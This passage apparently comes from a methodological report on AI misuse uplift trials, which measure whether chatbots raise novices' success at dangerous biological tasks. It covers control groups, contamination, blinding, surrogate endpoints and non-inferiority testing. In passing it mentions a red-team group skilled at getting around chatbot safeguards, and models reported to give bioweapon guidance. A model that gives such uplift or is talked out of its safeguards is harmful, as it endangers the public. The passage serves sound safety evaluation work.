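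All five uplift figures are correct, so readers can't interpret one without knowing which control it was measured against. Paskov and colleagues found that uplift researchers already use very different controls, including access to basic internet search, other software or human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so even people "without AI" have help from earlier technology.

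A control group with no tools makes the chatbot look most powerful, because the measured benefit includes facts anyone could have looked up. Few real attackers would lack an internet connection, so this control exaggerates the danger. A human expert is the most demanding comparison and suits the question of whether a chatbot could replace a scarce specialist, but a chatbot that does worse than the expert could still be dangerous. In the table, the chatbot does worse than the expert but still triples the success rate of people who have only the web without AI.

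The harder choice is whether the control group should use an internet without AI or the internet as it is. A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably choose the internet as it is, because one more model changes little if would-be attackers can already get nearly the same help elsewhere. But every company can make that argument. If six models in a row each add 5 points to the one before, the total rises by 30 points and no single trial finds a large effect. A government deciding how much to spend on other defences needs to know the total, which requires a control group without AI. A three-arm trial (no AI, existing AI and the new model) would serve both decisions, though it needs more participants.

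McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, quote a definition of uplift studies that compares AI with "status quo tools" such as internet search. The status quo changes, so the phrase needs a date. Under their reporting standard, evaluators who compare a model with people on benchmark tests should describe who those people were and how they were tested. Uplift researchers could do the same for the control arm by listing the permitted tools, the dates, and any AI features that stayed switched on.

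### An internet without AI

An internet-only control used to be easy to set up because researchers only had to keep people away from a few chatbots, but search engines and code editors now have AI built in. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) banned generative AI from one condition of a trial with programmers but left search engines available, even though some of these use AI behind the scenes. Researchers who want a stricter control can switch off AI summaries and block more sites, but they can't remove the web pages that chatbots helped to write.

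The more a study restricts what the control group may use, the less the group's tools resemble what people actually use. A strict control can still be useful as a fixed baseline, because comparing each new model with last year's model changes the baseline every year. But researchers should describe it as an artificial condition, not as ordinary life without the new model.

Some medical trials have also lost the use of a placebo control, because doctors can't ethically give patients a placebo once a treatment exists that prevents death. Huitfeldt (2001), commenting for a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, expected drug trials to rely increasingly on comparisons with existing treatments. These are often non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one.

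The international guideline on control groups is ICH E10, which FDA published in the United States as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). It covers five kinds of control: a placebo, no treatment, a different dose, another active treatment, and an external group such as earlier patients. Most have a counterpart in uplift studies. For example, an older model is an active treatment, and last year's internet-only participants would be an external group. The usual uplift trial, with an internet-only control group, is close to an add-on trial, in which everyone gets the standard treatment and only one arm also gets the new drug.

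ICH E10 is most useful to uplift researchers for its concept of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. If two drugs produce the same results, both may have worked or both may have failed. Similarly, if people have the same success rate with a new model as with an old one, readers can't tell whether both models help or neither does. The FDA recommends a three-arm trial that includes both a placebo and an established drug, and allows the placebo group to be smaller than the others. An uplift trial that compares two models could also include a small arm without AI.

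Under the same guideline, researchers who want to show that a drug does *not* cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it, to prove that the trial could have detected the effect. Misuse studies need the same safeguard, which would be an arm that gets help known to work, such as coaching from an expert. If coached novices do no better than novices with the internet alone, the task may be too hard or the time too short for any help to matter, and a finding of "no uplift" from the chatbot means little. The Active Site trial had no such arm, and so few people finished in either group that readers can't tell whether even a good human teacher would have made a difference in eight weeks.

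### When people ignore their assignment

A control group may also use things it isn't supposed to. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, so the true effect is 20 points. Then a quarter of the control arm secretly uses a chatbot (contamination), and a fifth of the AI arm never opens one:

| What happens | AI arm | Control arm | Measured gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone follows the rules | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
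| A quarter of the control arm uses AI | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| A fifth of the AI arm also never uses it | 26% | 15% | 11 points |

The control arm's success rate rises to 15% because three-quarters of its members succeed at a rate of 10% and a quarter at 30%. The AI arm's rate falls to 26% because a fifth of its members succeed at a rate of 10%. An intention-to-treat analysis gives the difference of 11 points, which is the effect of *assignment* in a trial where some people didn't follow theirs, not the effect of using AI.

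Researchers can recover the effect of use if they know how many people used AI. In the AI arm 80% did, and in the control arm 25% did, a difference of 0.55. Dividing 11 by 0.55 gives 20. Statisticians call the result the complier-average causal effect, because it applies to people who use AI if assigned to it and don't otherwise. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Researchers assigned people at random and kept everyone in the analysis.
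- Assignment affects success only by changing whether people use AI. If people in the control arm give up out of disappointment, this assumption fails.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they are told, using AI only if it is forbidden.
- People who don't use AI get no benefit from other people's use.
- "Using AI" means much the same thing in both arms, and researchers have measured it correctly.

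The last assumption is the weakest in practice, because people hide rule-breaking. If a quarter of the control arm used AI but only a tenth admits it, researchers would divide 11 by 0.70 instead of 0.55 and get about 16 points instead of 20. Even the right correction doesn't recover the precision lost to rule-breaking. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around 11 points runs from about 0 to 22, and dividing by 0.55 widens it to roughly 0 to 40. If everyone had followed the rules, it would have run from about 9 to 31.

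The correction also leaves out the quarter of participants who would use AI whatever their assignment. Suppose they gain 40 points from it, while everyone else gains 20. Their gains raise both arms by the same amount, so the gap is still 11 and the corrected effect is still 20, although the average for the whole group is 25. This omission is serious in a misuse study, because people who will break rules to get AI may resemble attackers more than the other participants do.

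Dilution shrinks the measured effect, which makes a drug trial cautious about finding a benefit but makes a safety trial understate the risk. Suppose an AI company has promised to add safeguards if its model raises success by 15 points or more. If the true effect is 20 points but the diluted trial measures only 11, the company releases the model without those safeguards. The FDA lists poor compliance and outside treatment among the flaws that hide real differences, and warns that researchers may have much less incentive to prevent such flaws when they hope to find no difference.

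A strict burden of proof would only partly solve this. If a company has to rule out a large effect, random noise makes this harder by widening the confidence interval, but contamination still makes it easier by moving the whole interval towards zero.

*Principles and Guidelines* makes intention-to-treat the primary analysis and the complier-average effect a sensitivity check, which is a sensible default for a study of benefits. The summary of a misuse study should give both estimates side by side, along with the share of each arm that used AI, because readers who see only the intention-to-treat estimate will underestimate what the model can do.

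### Preventing and detecting rule-breaking

Researchers can block AI sites on the network, hand out restricted laptops and keep logs or screen recordings. Even so, four control participants in Hong and colleagues' trial admitted using AI. A trial that people join from home, with a phone in reach, will probably have many more.

Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion to offer an "amnesty" after the study, letting participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This should produce more honest answers, provided researchers pay participants before asking. Announcing the amnesty at the start would be a mistake, since participants would then know they could cheat without penalty. Several interviewees preferred to reward people for following the rules and rely less on detecting violations.

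The same list of remedies includes removing rule-breakers from the data, but that would undo the randomization and could bias the result in either direction. If the most motivated people cheat, removing them leaves a weaker control group and exaggerates the uplift, while removing struggling people who cheat hides some of it. Researchers should keep everyone in the main comparison and use participants' admissions to estimate how many control participants used AI.

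### When advice spreads

Spillover can dilute a result even if no one in the control arm uses a chatbot. Suppose half the control arm overhears enough from people in the AI arm to raise their success rate by 10 points, half the full benefit. The control arm's overall success rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the gap between the arms shrinks from 20 points to 15. The logs show perfect compliance, so researchers adjusting for compliance would divide the gap by 1 and leave the estimate too low.

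Separate rooms, staggered schedules and recruiting people who don't know each other all help keep participants from sharing advice across arms. If participants have to work together, researchers can randomize whole groups, such as classes or laboratories, so that advice mostly stays within one arm. This makes the results less precise, because members of a group tend to have similar results. To estimate the loss, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. For classes of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so 200 people in ten classes provide about as much information as 103 people randomized individually. With only ten classes, chance can also easily make the arms unequal, since one unusually good teacher could affect a tenth of the sample.

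Group randomization also changes the question, because it measures the effect of giving a whole group access to AI, including whatever its members teach each other. That is the wrong effect for a study of lone attackers, but for a study of organised groups it may be closer to the real threat than the effect measured by keeping participants apart.

### Who can be blinded

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control group a matching interface with the AI features disabled. This keeps the effect of a better layout from being mistaken for an effect of the model, but it doesn't blind participants, because people who type questions to a chatbot know that they have one.

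Blinding is easier when the control group also gets a chatbot. The FDA says it may be easier to conceal which dose of a drug patients are taking than whether they are taking it at all. Similarly, researchers comparing an old model with a new one could give both the same plain interface and not tell participants which they have. Some would guess from the quality of the answers, so researchers should ask for their guesses at the end.

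Trials of surgery and psychotherapy have similar difficulties. Surgeons can sometimes blind patients with a sham operation, making an incision but leaving out the repair, but the surgeon still knows which operation it was. In psychotherapy, both patient and therapist know which treatment they are using, and the patient often rates their own symptoms as the outcome. Using a blinded assessor can't remove the effect of the patient's hopes on that rating. Participants in an uplift trial are as hard to blind as psychotherapy patients, but the outcome is usually more like a surgical one because it doesn't rely on participants rating themselves. If the task is to build a radio, an assessor can test whether it works, and the builder's opinion of chatbots won't affect that test.

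The FDA accepts an unblinded, untreated control group when blinding is impractical and the outcomes are objective. It wants people who don't know the assignments to judge outcomes and to decide whom to include in the analysis. Uplift researchers can easily do both, as the Active Site team largely did. Analysts can work with arms labelled "A" and "B" until they have decided whom to exclude.

Written work, such as a plan or an essay, is harder to judge blind because graders may recognise a chatbot's style and mark the work up or down for it. Removing file details and shuffling the order, as *Principles and Guidelines* advises, won't disguise the prose. Researchers could have someone rewrite every answer in the same format before grading, or at least ask graders to guess which arm each answer came from and report how often they were right.

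### Are expectations a bias or part of the treatment?

Even when assessors are blinded, participants' beliefs can still change how they work. Someone who believes a chatbot makes the task possible may persist longer, and someone randomly assigned to work without it may not bother trying. Paskov and colleagues say researchers have to decide whether to treat such effects as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use.

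Those who call this enthusiasm a distortion want to know what the model can do. If half of a 10-point effect comes from enthusiasm, a trial of the same model after the enthusiasm has faded would find 5 points, and comparing the two trials would mislead. Others reply that real users also know they are using AI. A novice who attempts something dangerous only because a chatbot makes it seem manageable has still become more dangerous, and a trial that removed this confidence would understate the risk.

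Both arguments are sound, but they apply mainly to the AI arm. It is harder to argue that the control arm's disappointment is part of real life, because people outside a trial who have never had AI haven't just watched others receive it. Researchers should therefore try to reduce disappointment in the control arm, for example by promising access to AI after the trial. In the AI arm, they should measure participants' confidence without trying to remove it.

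Hong and colleagues found that participants' beliefs about AI can shift a good deal during a trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Reported effort stayed similar in both arms, so the change in belief may not have affected the result much. Logs of active working time would be better evidence of effort than questionnaires. A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen members of the AI arm an enthusiastic introduction to the chatbot and the rest a sober one, then compare their results.

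### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR showed how far people's beliefs about their performance can differ from their actual performance. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve) and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, predicted how long each would take with and without AI, and then learned whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

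Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

Contamination is unlikely to explain the delay. In a sample of screen recordings, programmers used AI in three of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, and didn't prompt a model in 16.4% of those where it was allowed. Such dilution normally pulls an effect towards zero and wouldn't turn a time saving into a delay. The programmers timed themselves and weren't blinded, which is a more serious concern, but the recording lengths gave almost the same result as the reported times.

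Expectations may have contributed to the delay. Participants were free to ignore the AI, so an unhelpful tool should not have slowed them down much. Becker and colleagues think overconfidence led them to keep using it, and several participants said that being in the experiment made them overuse it. High expectations usually make a treatment look better in a trial, but here they may have made the AI look worse. Researchers therefore can't assume that the uplift measured in an unblinded trial is an upper limit on the true uplift.

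Assigning tasks instead of people to the AI and AI-free conditions made this small trial possible, because each programmer served as their own control. But a programmer could learn something from AI on Monday and apply it to an AI-free task on Tuesday. In a trial of whether novices can learn a dangerous skill, that spillover would ruin the comparison.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

After the 2025 trial, one participant said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work. By the follow-up, this reluctance to work without AI had become the main problem. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. For the returning programmers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38% less to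 9% more. For the new ones, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment worse.

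Holding back tasks can hide most of an effect even when the randomization works. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and the other six to nine hours each, saving 38% of the total time. If the programmer submits only the six tasks on which AI makes little difference, because doing the other four without it would be too painful, the measured saving is 10%. That figure is correct for the six submitted tasks but not for all ten, which are the tasks people wanted to know about.

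METR concludes its estimates are probably a lower bound, which seems likely but not certain. Taking AI away from people who depend on it can also exaggerate its benefit. Say a task took someone 60 minutes before they had AI, takes 45 with it, and would now take 75 without it because they are out of practice. A trial today would find that AI saves 40% of their time, but it saves 25% compared with how they worked before they had it. The FDA gives a similar warning about trials in which patients already taking a drug are randomly assigned to continue or stop. Stopping can itself make patients worse, so a drug that no longer does any good may still appear to work.

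These problems affect misuse trials less, because researchers choose the tasks and novices have no laboratory skills to lose. But novices can get out of practice at searching the web and reading manuals. If people in an internet-only arm usually rely on chatbots, they may do worse than a similar group would have done in 2020, which would make the uplift look larger.

When people refuse to join a control group, researchers can use surveys instead. In May, METR (2026) published one in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers had been in 2025. Much of the reported gain may be real, since AI tools had improved greatly by then, but a survey without a comparison group can't show how much.

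METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and a return to tasks that the researchers set. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but it expects that this would put off even more of them. Uplift researchers could also borrow two methods that medicine uses to make an unpopular control easier to accept. One is a placebo period that lasts only for the first part of the trial, and the other is unequal odds, such as two patients on the drug for every one on placebo. Researchers should also ask everyone who declines whether they did so because they might lose AI, and publish the number in the participant flow diagram, because a trial can lose its heaviest AI users before randomization and show no sign of a problem afterward.

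## Can volunteers and test tasks stand in for attackers and real harm?

Researchers testing a heart drug can usually recruit people with heart disease and count how many of them die. Researchers running a misuse study can't recruit terrorists or let anyone build a weapon, so they use volunteers in place of attackers and a safe task in place of the attack. Either substitution can make the result misleading, even if the researchers randomize well.

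### What volunteers should have in common with attackers

McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed people with first-hand experience of uplift studies, point out that researchers have to make assumptions about which features of an attacker matter most. Five probably matter in most studies:

| Feature | How volunteers may differ from attackers | What researchers can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | They may know more biology, or less, or be better with chatbots | Define "novice" or "expert" in advance and test everyone's ability |
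| Motivation | They want to be paid and can quit at no cost | Reward progress equally in both arms |
| Time | They have days or weeks, while an attacker may have years | Run longer trials and report whether people were still improving at the end |
| Resources | Researchers hand them a working laboratory | List everything supplied, and study the missing steps separately |
| Teamwork | They usually work alone | Randomize teams as well as individuals |

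The easiest people to recruit are often a poor match for real attackers. According to McCaslin and colleagues, AI company staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with security clearances may know far more about the subject. Hong and colleagues advertised for laboratory novices around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Half of these novices came from biological fields, so they may already have known some biology.

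Screening can change the results of both arms. In the internet-only arm of that trial, people who scored higher on the reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. A trial that recruits unusually able people may therefore have a high success rate even without AI. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of AI depended on reasoning ability, but their trial was too small to rule out such a link.

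The effect of pay is harder to predict. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. McCaslin and colleagues suggest adding bonuses for milestones, because real attackers may be highly motivated and persistent. Better incentives will probably raise success rates, but they could raise or lower the uplift. Suppose half-hearted volunteers succeed 5% of the time without AI and 15% with it. Determined people might read the manuals anyway and succeed 25% of the time without AI and 30% with it, so a study of half-hearted volunteers would overstate the uplift. Or they might get more out of the chatbot and go from 10% to 40%, so the study would understate it.

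Researchers could find out which is true by randomizing the size of the bonus within each arm. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies of how people make decisions with AI, argues that researchers should document their incentives and fit them to the study's goals. But no bonus can reproduce an attacker's ideology or fear of arrest.

Training participants to use AI has a similar influence. Most of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should receive training or already know the tools. But if only the AI arm gets a lesson, and the lesson uses laboratory examples, that arm also learns some biology, which then counts toward the chatbot's measured effect. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training everyone before randomization, without examples from the study tasks. But general lessons may not teach the techniques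 that would help most. Some of McCaslin's interviewees also saw people rely on AI too much and forget that they could search the web.

Uplift can differ between individuals and teams, and which group gains more can depend on whether uplift is measured as a relative increase or in percentage points. Suppose a task requires three skills, and 30% of people have each one, independently of the others. One person has all three 2.7% of the time, while a team of three covers them all 28% of the time. If a chatbot fully replaces one skill, those figures rise to 9% and 43%. The individual's chance more than triples but rises by only 6 percentage points, while the team's chance grows by about half, or 15 points.

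*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states. They may gain little relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they can combine it with specialists and advanced laboratories. Insiders also differ because they can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. Researchers should therefore report uplift separately for each kind of user instead of extrapolating from one.

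### Novices or experts?

The main reason to test novices is that most of the few people who want to commit mass murder will be novices, since vastly more people lack biological training than have it. Experts are worth testing mainly because a new model will probably help them first, as they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. A company that waits until novices succeed in its tests could release several models that already help trained people.

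The second argument has some historical support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. AI might be most dangerous when used by people like these, who have some expertise but lack a particular piece of knowledge.

The expected number of extra successful attacks from a group is the number of people in it who would try, multiplied by how much AI raises each person's chance of success. Suppose 100 novices and one expert would try. If AI adds 5 percentage points to the expert's chance and 0.01 points to each novice's, the expert accounts for most of the added risk (0.05 expected successes against 0.01). If AI instead adds 0.1 points to each novice's chance, the novices account for most of it (0.1 against 0.05). No affordable trial could distinguish 0.1 points from zero.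 Advocates of testing novices may therefore be right that novices account for most of the added risk, but a trial could still fail to detect the effect.

Experts are difficult to study because they are scarce and differ widely in what they know. Researchers can reduce the effect of these differences with a crossover trial, in which each expert does two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without. Each expert then serves as their own control, as in METR's trial of programmers, but those who use AI first may carry what they learned into the task without it. AI developers have tested experts on written tasks, but published laboratory trials have so far mostly involved novices.

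A finding of no uplift for novices doesn't show that experts would get none. If researchers can fund only one more laboratory trial, the best participants may be people with intermediate skills, such as biology graduates who have never done the particular task. They are much more numerous than specialists, and they would probably benefit from a better model before complete beginners do.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

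Medicine has long used surrogate endpoints, which are easier to measure than the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. ICH E9 describes three kinds of evidence for a surrogate: a plausible biological link to the outcome, data showing that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials showing that a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the outcome. The last kind is the hardest to get, and without it a surrogate can be badly misleading.

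In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, and the doctors hoped that suppressing the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave the drugs to survivors, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats, the surrogate for risk of death, but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

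A written plan could fail as a surrogate in much the same way. Suppose that without AI, people with a good plan succeed in the laboratory 40% of the time and people with a poor plan 5% of the time. A fifth of them write good plans, so 12% succeed overall. If AI raises the share of good plans to 60%, a researcher who trusts the surrogate will predict a 26% success rate. But if everyone with a good plan now copies it from a chatbot without understanding it, and only 10% of them succeed, the true rate is 8%, which is lower than without AI even though more people have good plans.

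A study that tests only written plans could also understate the danger, because a chatbot might add nothing to a plan but help people recover when an experiment goes wrong. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without improving the skill in question, and that a test may cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier. Many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought purely written tasks were highly dubious stand-ins for a realistic threat.

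Researchers could validate some surrogates by testing several models in both written tasks and laboratory trials, then checking whether the models that help people more on the written tasks also help them more in the laboratory. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes benchmark-based surrogates for uplift, along with shared forecasting tools that researchers would update as experimental results accumulate. The plan is sensible, but there are not yet enough laboratory trials to make such forecasts reliable.

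The link between laboratory skill and real harm cannot be validated this way, because nobody can run the trial and there are few real cases to learn from. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

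### RAND's study of attack plans

Mouton and colleagues at RAND ran one of the first uplift studies of biological weapons, using chatbots from summer 2023. Fifteen teams of three researchers played malicious groups. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan for one of four scenarios. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, while eight had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9.

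Plans written with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written without one (P = 0.64). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8, so a large average benefit from those chatbots is unlikely. None of the plans was rated satisfactory.

The three extra teams produced more varied results. Two had little experience with biology or chatbots and, despite having AI, got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and got the highest score, though judging by its chat logs, this seemed to come from its members' own reading. The specialists also did not discuss its plan as a group, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. This is a serious problem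 with only four control teams, because one weak team can noticeably change the comparison.

The researchers also considered why they had found no difference. The participants may have been poor stand-ins for attackers, the study's design may have prevented realistic plans, or planning such an attack may simply be very hard. Either of the first two would have produced a null result even if the chatbots had been dangerous. Teams using one of the chatbots complained that it often refused to help, so the result is weak evidence about the same model without safeguards.

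According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the report and its press release concluded that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. That conclusion was too broad for a study of two chatbots and written plans. The report's key findings are more cautious. They also state that the researchers had not measured how far the models were from being useful and that future models needed monitoring.

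A year later, RAND published nearly the opposite conclusion about newer models. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon. Its evidence is examples of what models told users, which show that the models would give guidance but not how much this added to what users could find on the internet.

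*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real uplift", which means that a beginner becomes able to perform a complex technical task. It describes a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common research procedure, with or without ChatGPT o1. The much larger Active Site trial followed the same approach.

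### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with some of the same mid-2025 models. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to coding problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it.

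The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare successes with failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to 18% accuracy, about 3.5 times as high. The claim in the paper's abstract that AI-assisted novices were 4.16 times "more accurate" therefore confuses the odds ratio with the ratio of accuracies. The gap between the two ratios would be much greater on an easier test. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

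The AI arm did better on seven of the eight sets. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 28%, compared with 5% for the other arm. The exception was a long virology task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which may have replaced much of the help AI would have provided.

The researchers randomized only the coding tasks, assigning each of 47 people with technical backgrounds to one condition. Another ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, did the other six sets of tasks, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern, and they produced most of the study's answers. The fixed pattern is unlikely to explain the gap, which is large and consistent, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general.

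AI-assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. This comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and the AI-assisted novices scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. Those novices would have done better by copying answers from the right model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people used the models poorly and may have trusted them too little.

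Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was an exception. The novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%, but some participants had found its questions online, so this is weak evidence that people added anything. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. When the AI alone scores highest, uplift measured in today's users probably understates what they could achieve by handing the whole task to the AI.

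The finding about safeguards is less certain than it sounds. Scale AI, which ran the study with several partners, says nearly 90% of participants indicated no meaningful barriers to getting sensitive information. That figure counts the 89.6% whose written comments gave no sign of such difficulty, but some of them may have met a refusal and not mentioned it.

### Why the laboratory result was different

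The Active Site trial found no significant uplift on its primary outcome, completing three core laboratory tasks. It is tempting to conclude that AI helps with knowledge but not with practical work, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Questions and coding problems on a computer | Physical work with a goal but no instructions |
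| Main result | Accuracy | Completing all three core tasks |
| Participants | 57, of whom ten gave most of the answers | 153 |
| Assignment | Partly random | Random |
| AI experience | Some had evaluated models or practised prompting | Four hours of training for everyone |
| Safeguards | Switched on | Safety classifiers switched off |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Eight weeks |
| Pay | $28 or $50 an hour | Hourly pay and a completion bonus |

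The task is probably the most important difference. A test question already contains the right technical terms, and a participant can paste it into a chatbot. In a laboratory, a novice first has to notice that something is wrong, then describe the problem, judge the chatbot's answer and carry out the steps by hand. Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that experts write the benchmark questions. But differences in pay, time and experience may also have contributed, and the two studies can't separate their effects.

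Chance may also account for some of the gap. As an odds ratio, the primary laboratory result is about 0.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.0. The top of that interval overlaps with the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to use the same models or none, then give everyone both kinds of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure.

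### What a harmless task can show

Even a sound null result applies only to the route that participants tried. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct one dangerous virus, using either an unreleased version of the model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. Beam's developers acknowledge that the result was not statistically significant and may not apply to other threats. They still conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no arm without AI.

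Researchers usually choose the route to harm in advance, whereas attackers can look for the easiest one. Suppose there are five routes to serious harm, and a model has an independent 10% chance of giving dangerous help with each. The chance that it helps with at least one is 41%. A trial that rules out one route completely lowers this only to 34%. Real routes share some skills, so a null result on one should be somewhat more reassuring than this. Researchers could let participants choose their own methods, but McCaslin and colleagues note that supplying equipment for every option may not be feasible.

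If people fail at a harmless substitute that is easier than the real task, they would probably fail at the real task too, given the same time and tools. If they succeed, they may still lack something the real task requires. When the substitute is harder than the real task, success is the more informative result. The Active Site tasks were easier in important respects, since participants received a working laboratory and materials. The low completion rate is therefore some evidence that similar novices, with the same models and eight weeks, would also have failed at the real work. It is much weaker evidence about a team with two years.

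Splitting a dangerous process into separate harmless tasks makes a trial safer but can hide the combined effect of small gains. Suppose the process has five steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one without AI and 60% with it. If the steps are independent and each allows only one attempt, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%. A trial with 100 people in each arm would have only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference on any given step, even though AI more than doubles the chance of completing the whole process.

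## How much statistical evidence should a safety trial require?

A trial with a 30% chance of detecting a real effect will usually miss it, and the researchers will report no statistically significant difference. When this happens in drug approval, patients may lose a useful drug, but regulators accept that risk because they mainly want to keep useless drugs off the market. Trials are therefore usually designed to give a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, while a useful one often has a 10% or 20% chance of failing.

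A misuse study that borrows clinical trials' error rates guards more strictly against the less serious error. In a misuse study, a false positive causes alarm about a harmless model and leads its developer to add unnecessary safeguards, while a false negative makes a dangerous model look harmless. Under the borrowed conventions, researchers would accept a risk of a false negative four to eight times as high as the risk of a false positive.

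Readers make this worse when they take "not significant" to mean "safe". A high P value can mean that the model doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to tell.

### Testing a claim that a model is safe

To support a claim of safety, researchers have to reverse the burden of proof. They start by assuming that the model raises success by some unacceptable amount, called the margin, and conclude otherwise only if the data contradict that assumption. Medicine already has tests that work this way. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains them with 95% confidence intervals. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the tests would work like this in an uplift study:

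- In a superiority test, the whole interval for the AI arm's advantage must lie above zero. This supports a claim that the model helps.
- In a non-inferiority test, the whole interval must lie below 5 points. In a misuse study, more successes are the worse outcome, so the AI arm must not have many more of them.
- In an equivalence test, the whole interval must lie between −5 and 5 points. This supports a claim that the model makes little difference in either direction.

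To support a claim of "no meaningful uplift", researchers need the non-inferiority test. An equivalence test would also require them to show that the model doesn't make novices much worse at the task, which is irrelevant to misuse. The closest medical counterpart is what the European Medicines Agency calls non-inferior safety, where researchers show that a drug doesn't cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction.

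A single interval can pass both the superiority and the non-inferiority test, or neither:

| 95% interval for uplift | Significant uplift? | Rise of 5 points ruled out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 to 3 points | No | Yes |
| −10 to 7 points | No | No |
| 1 to 4 points | Yes | Yes |
| 2 to 12 points | Yes | No |

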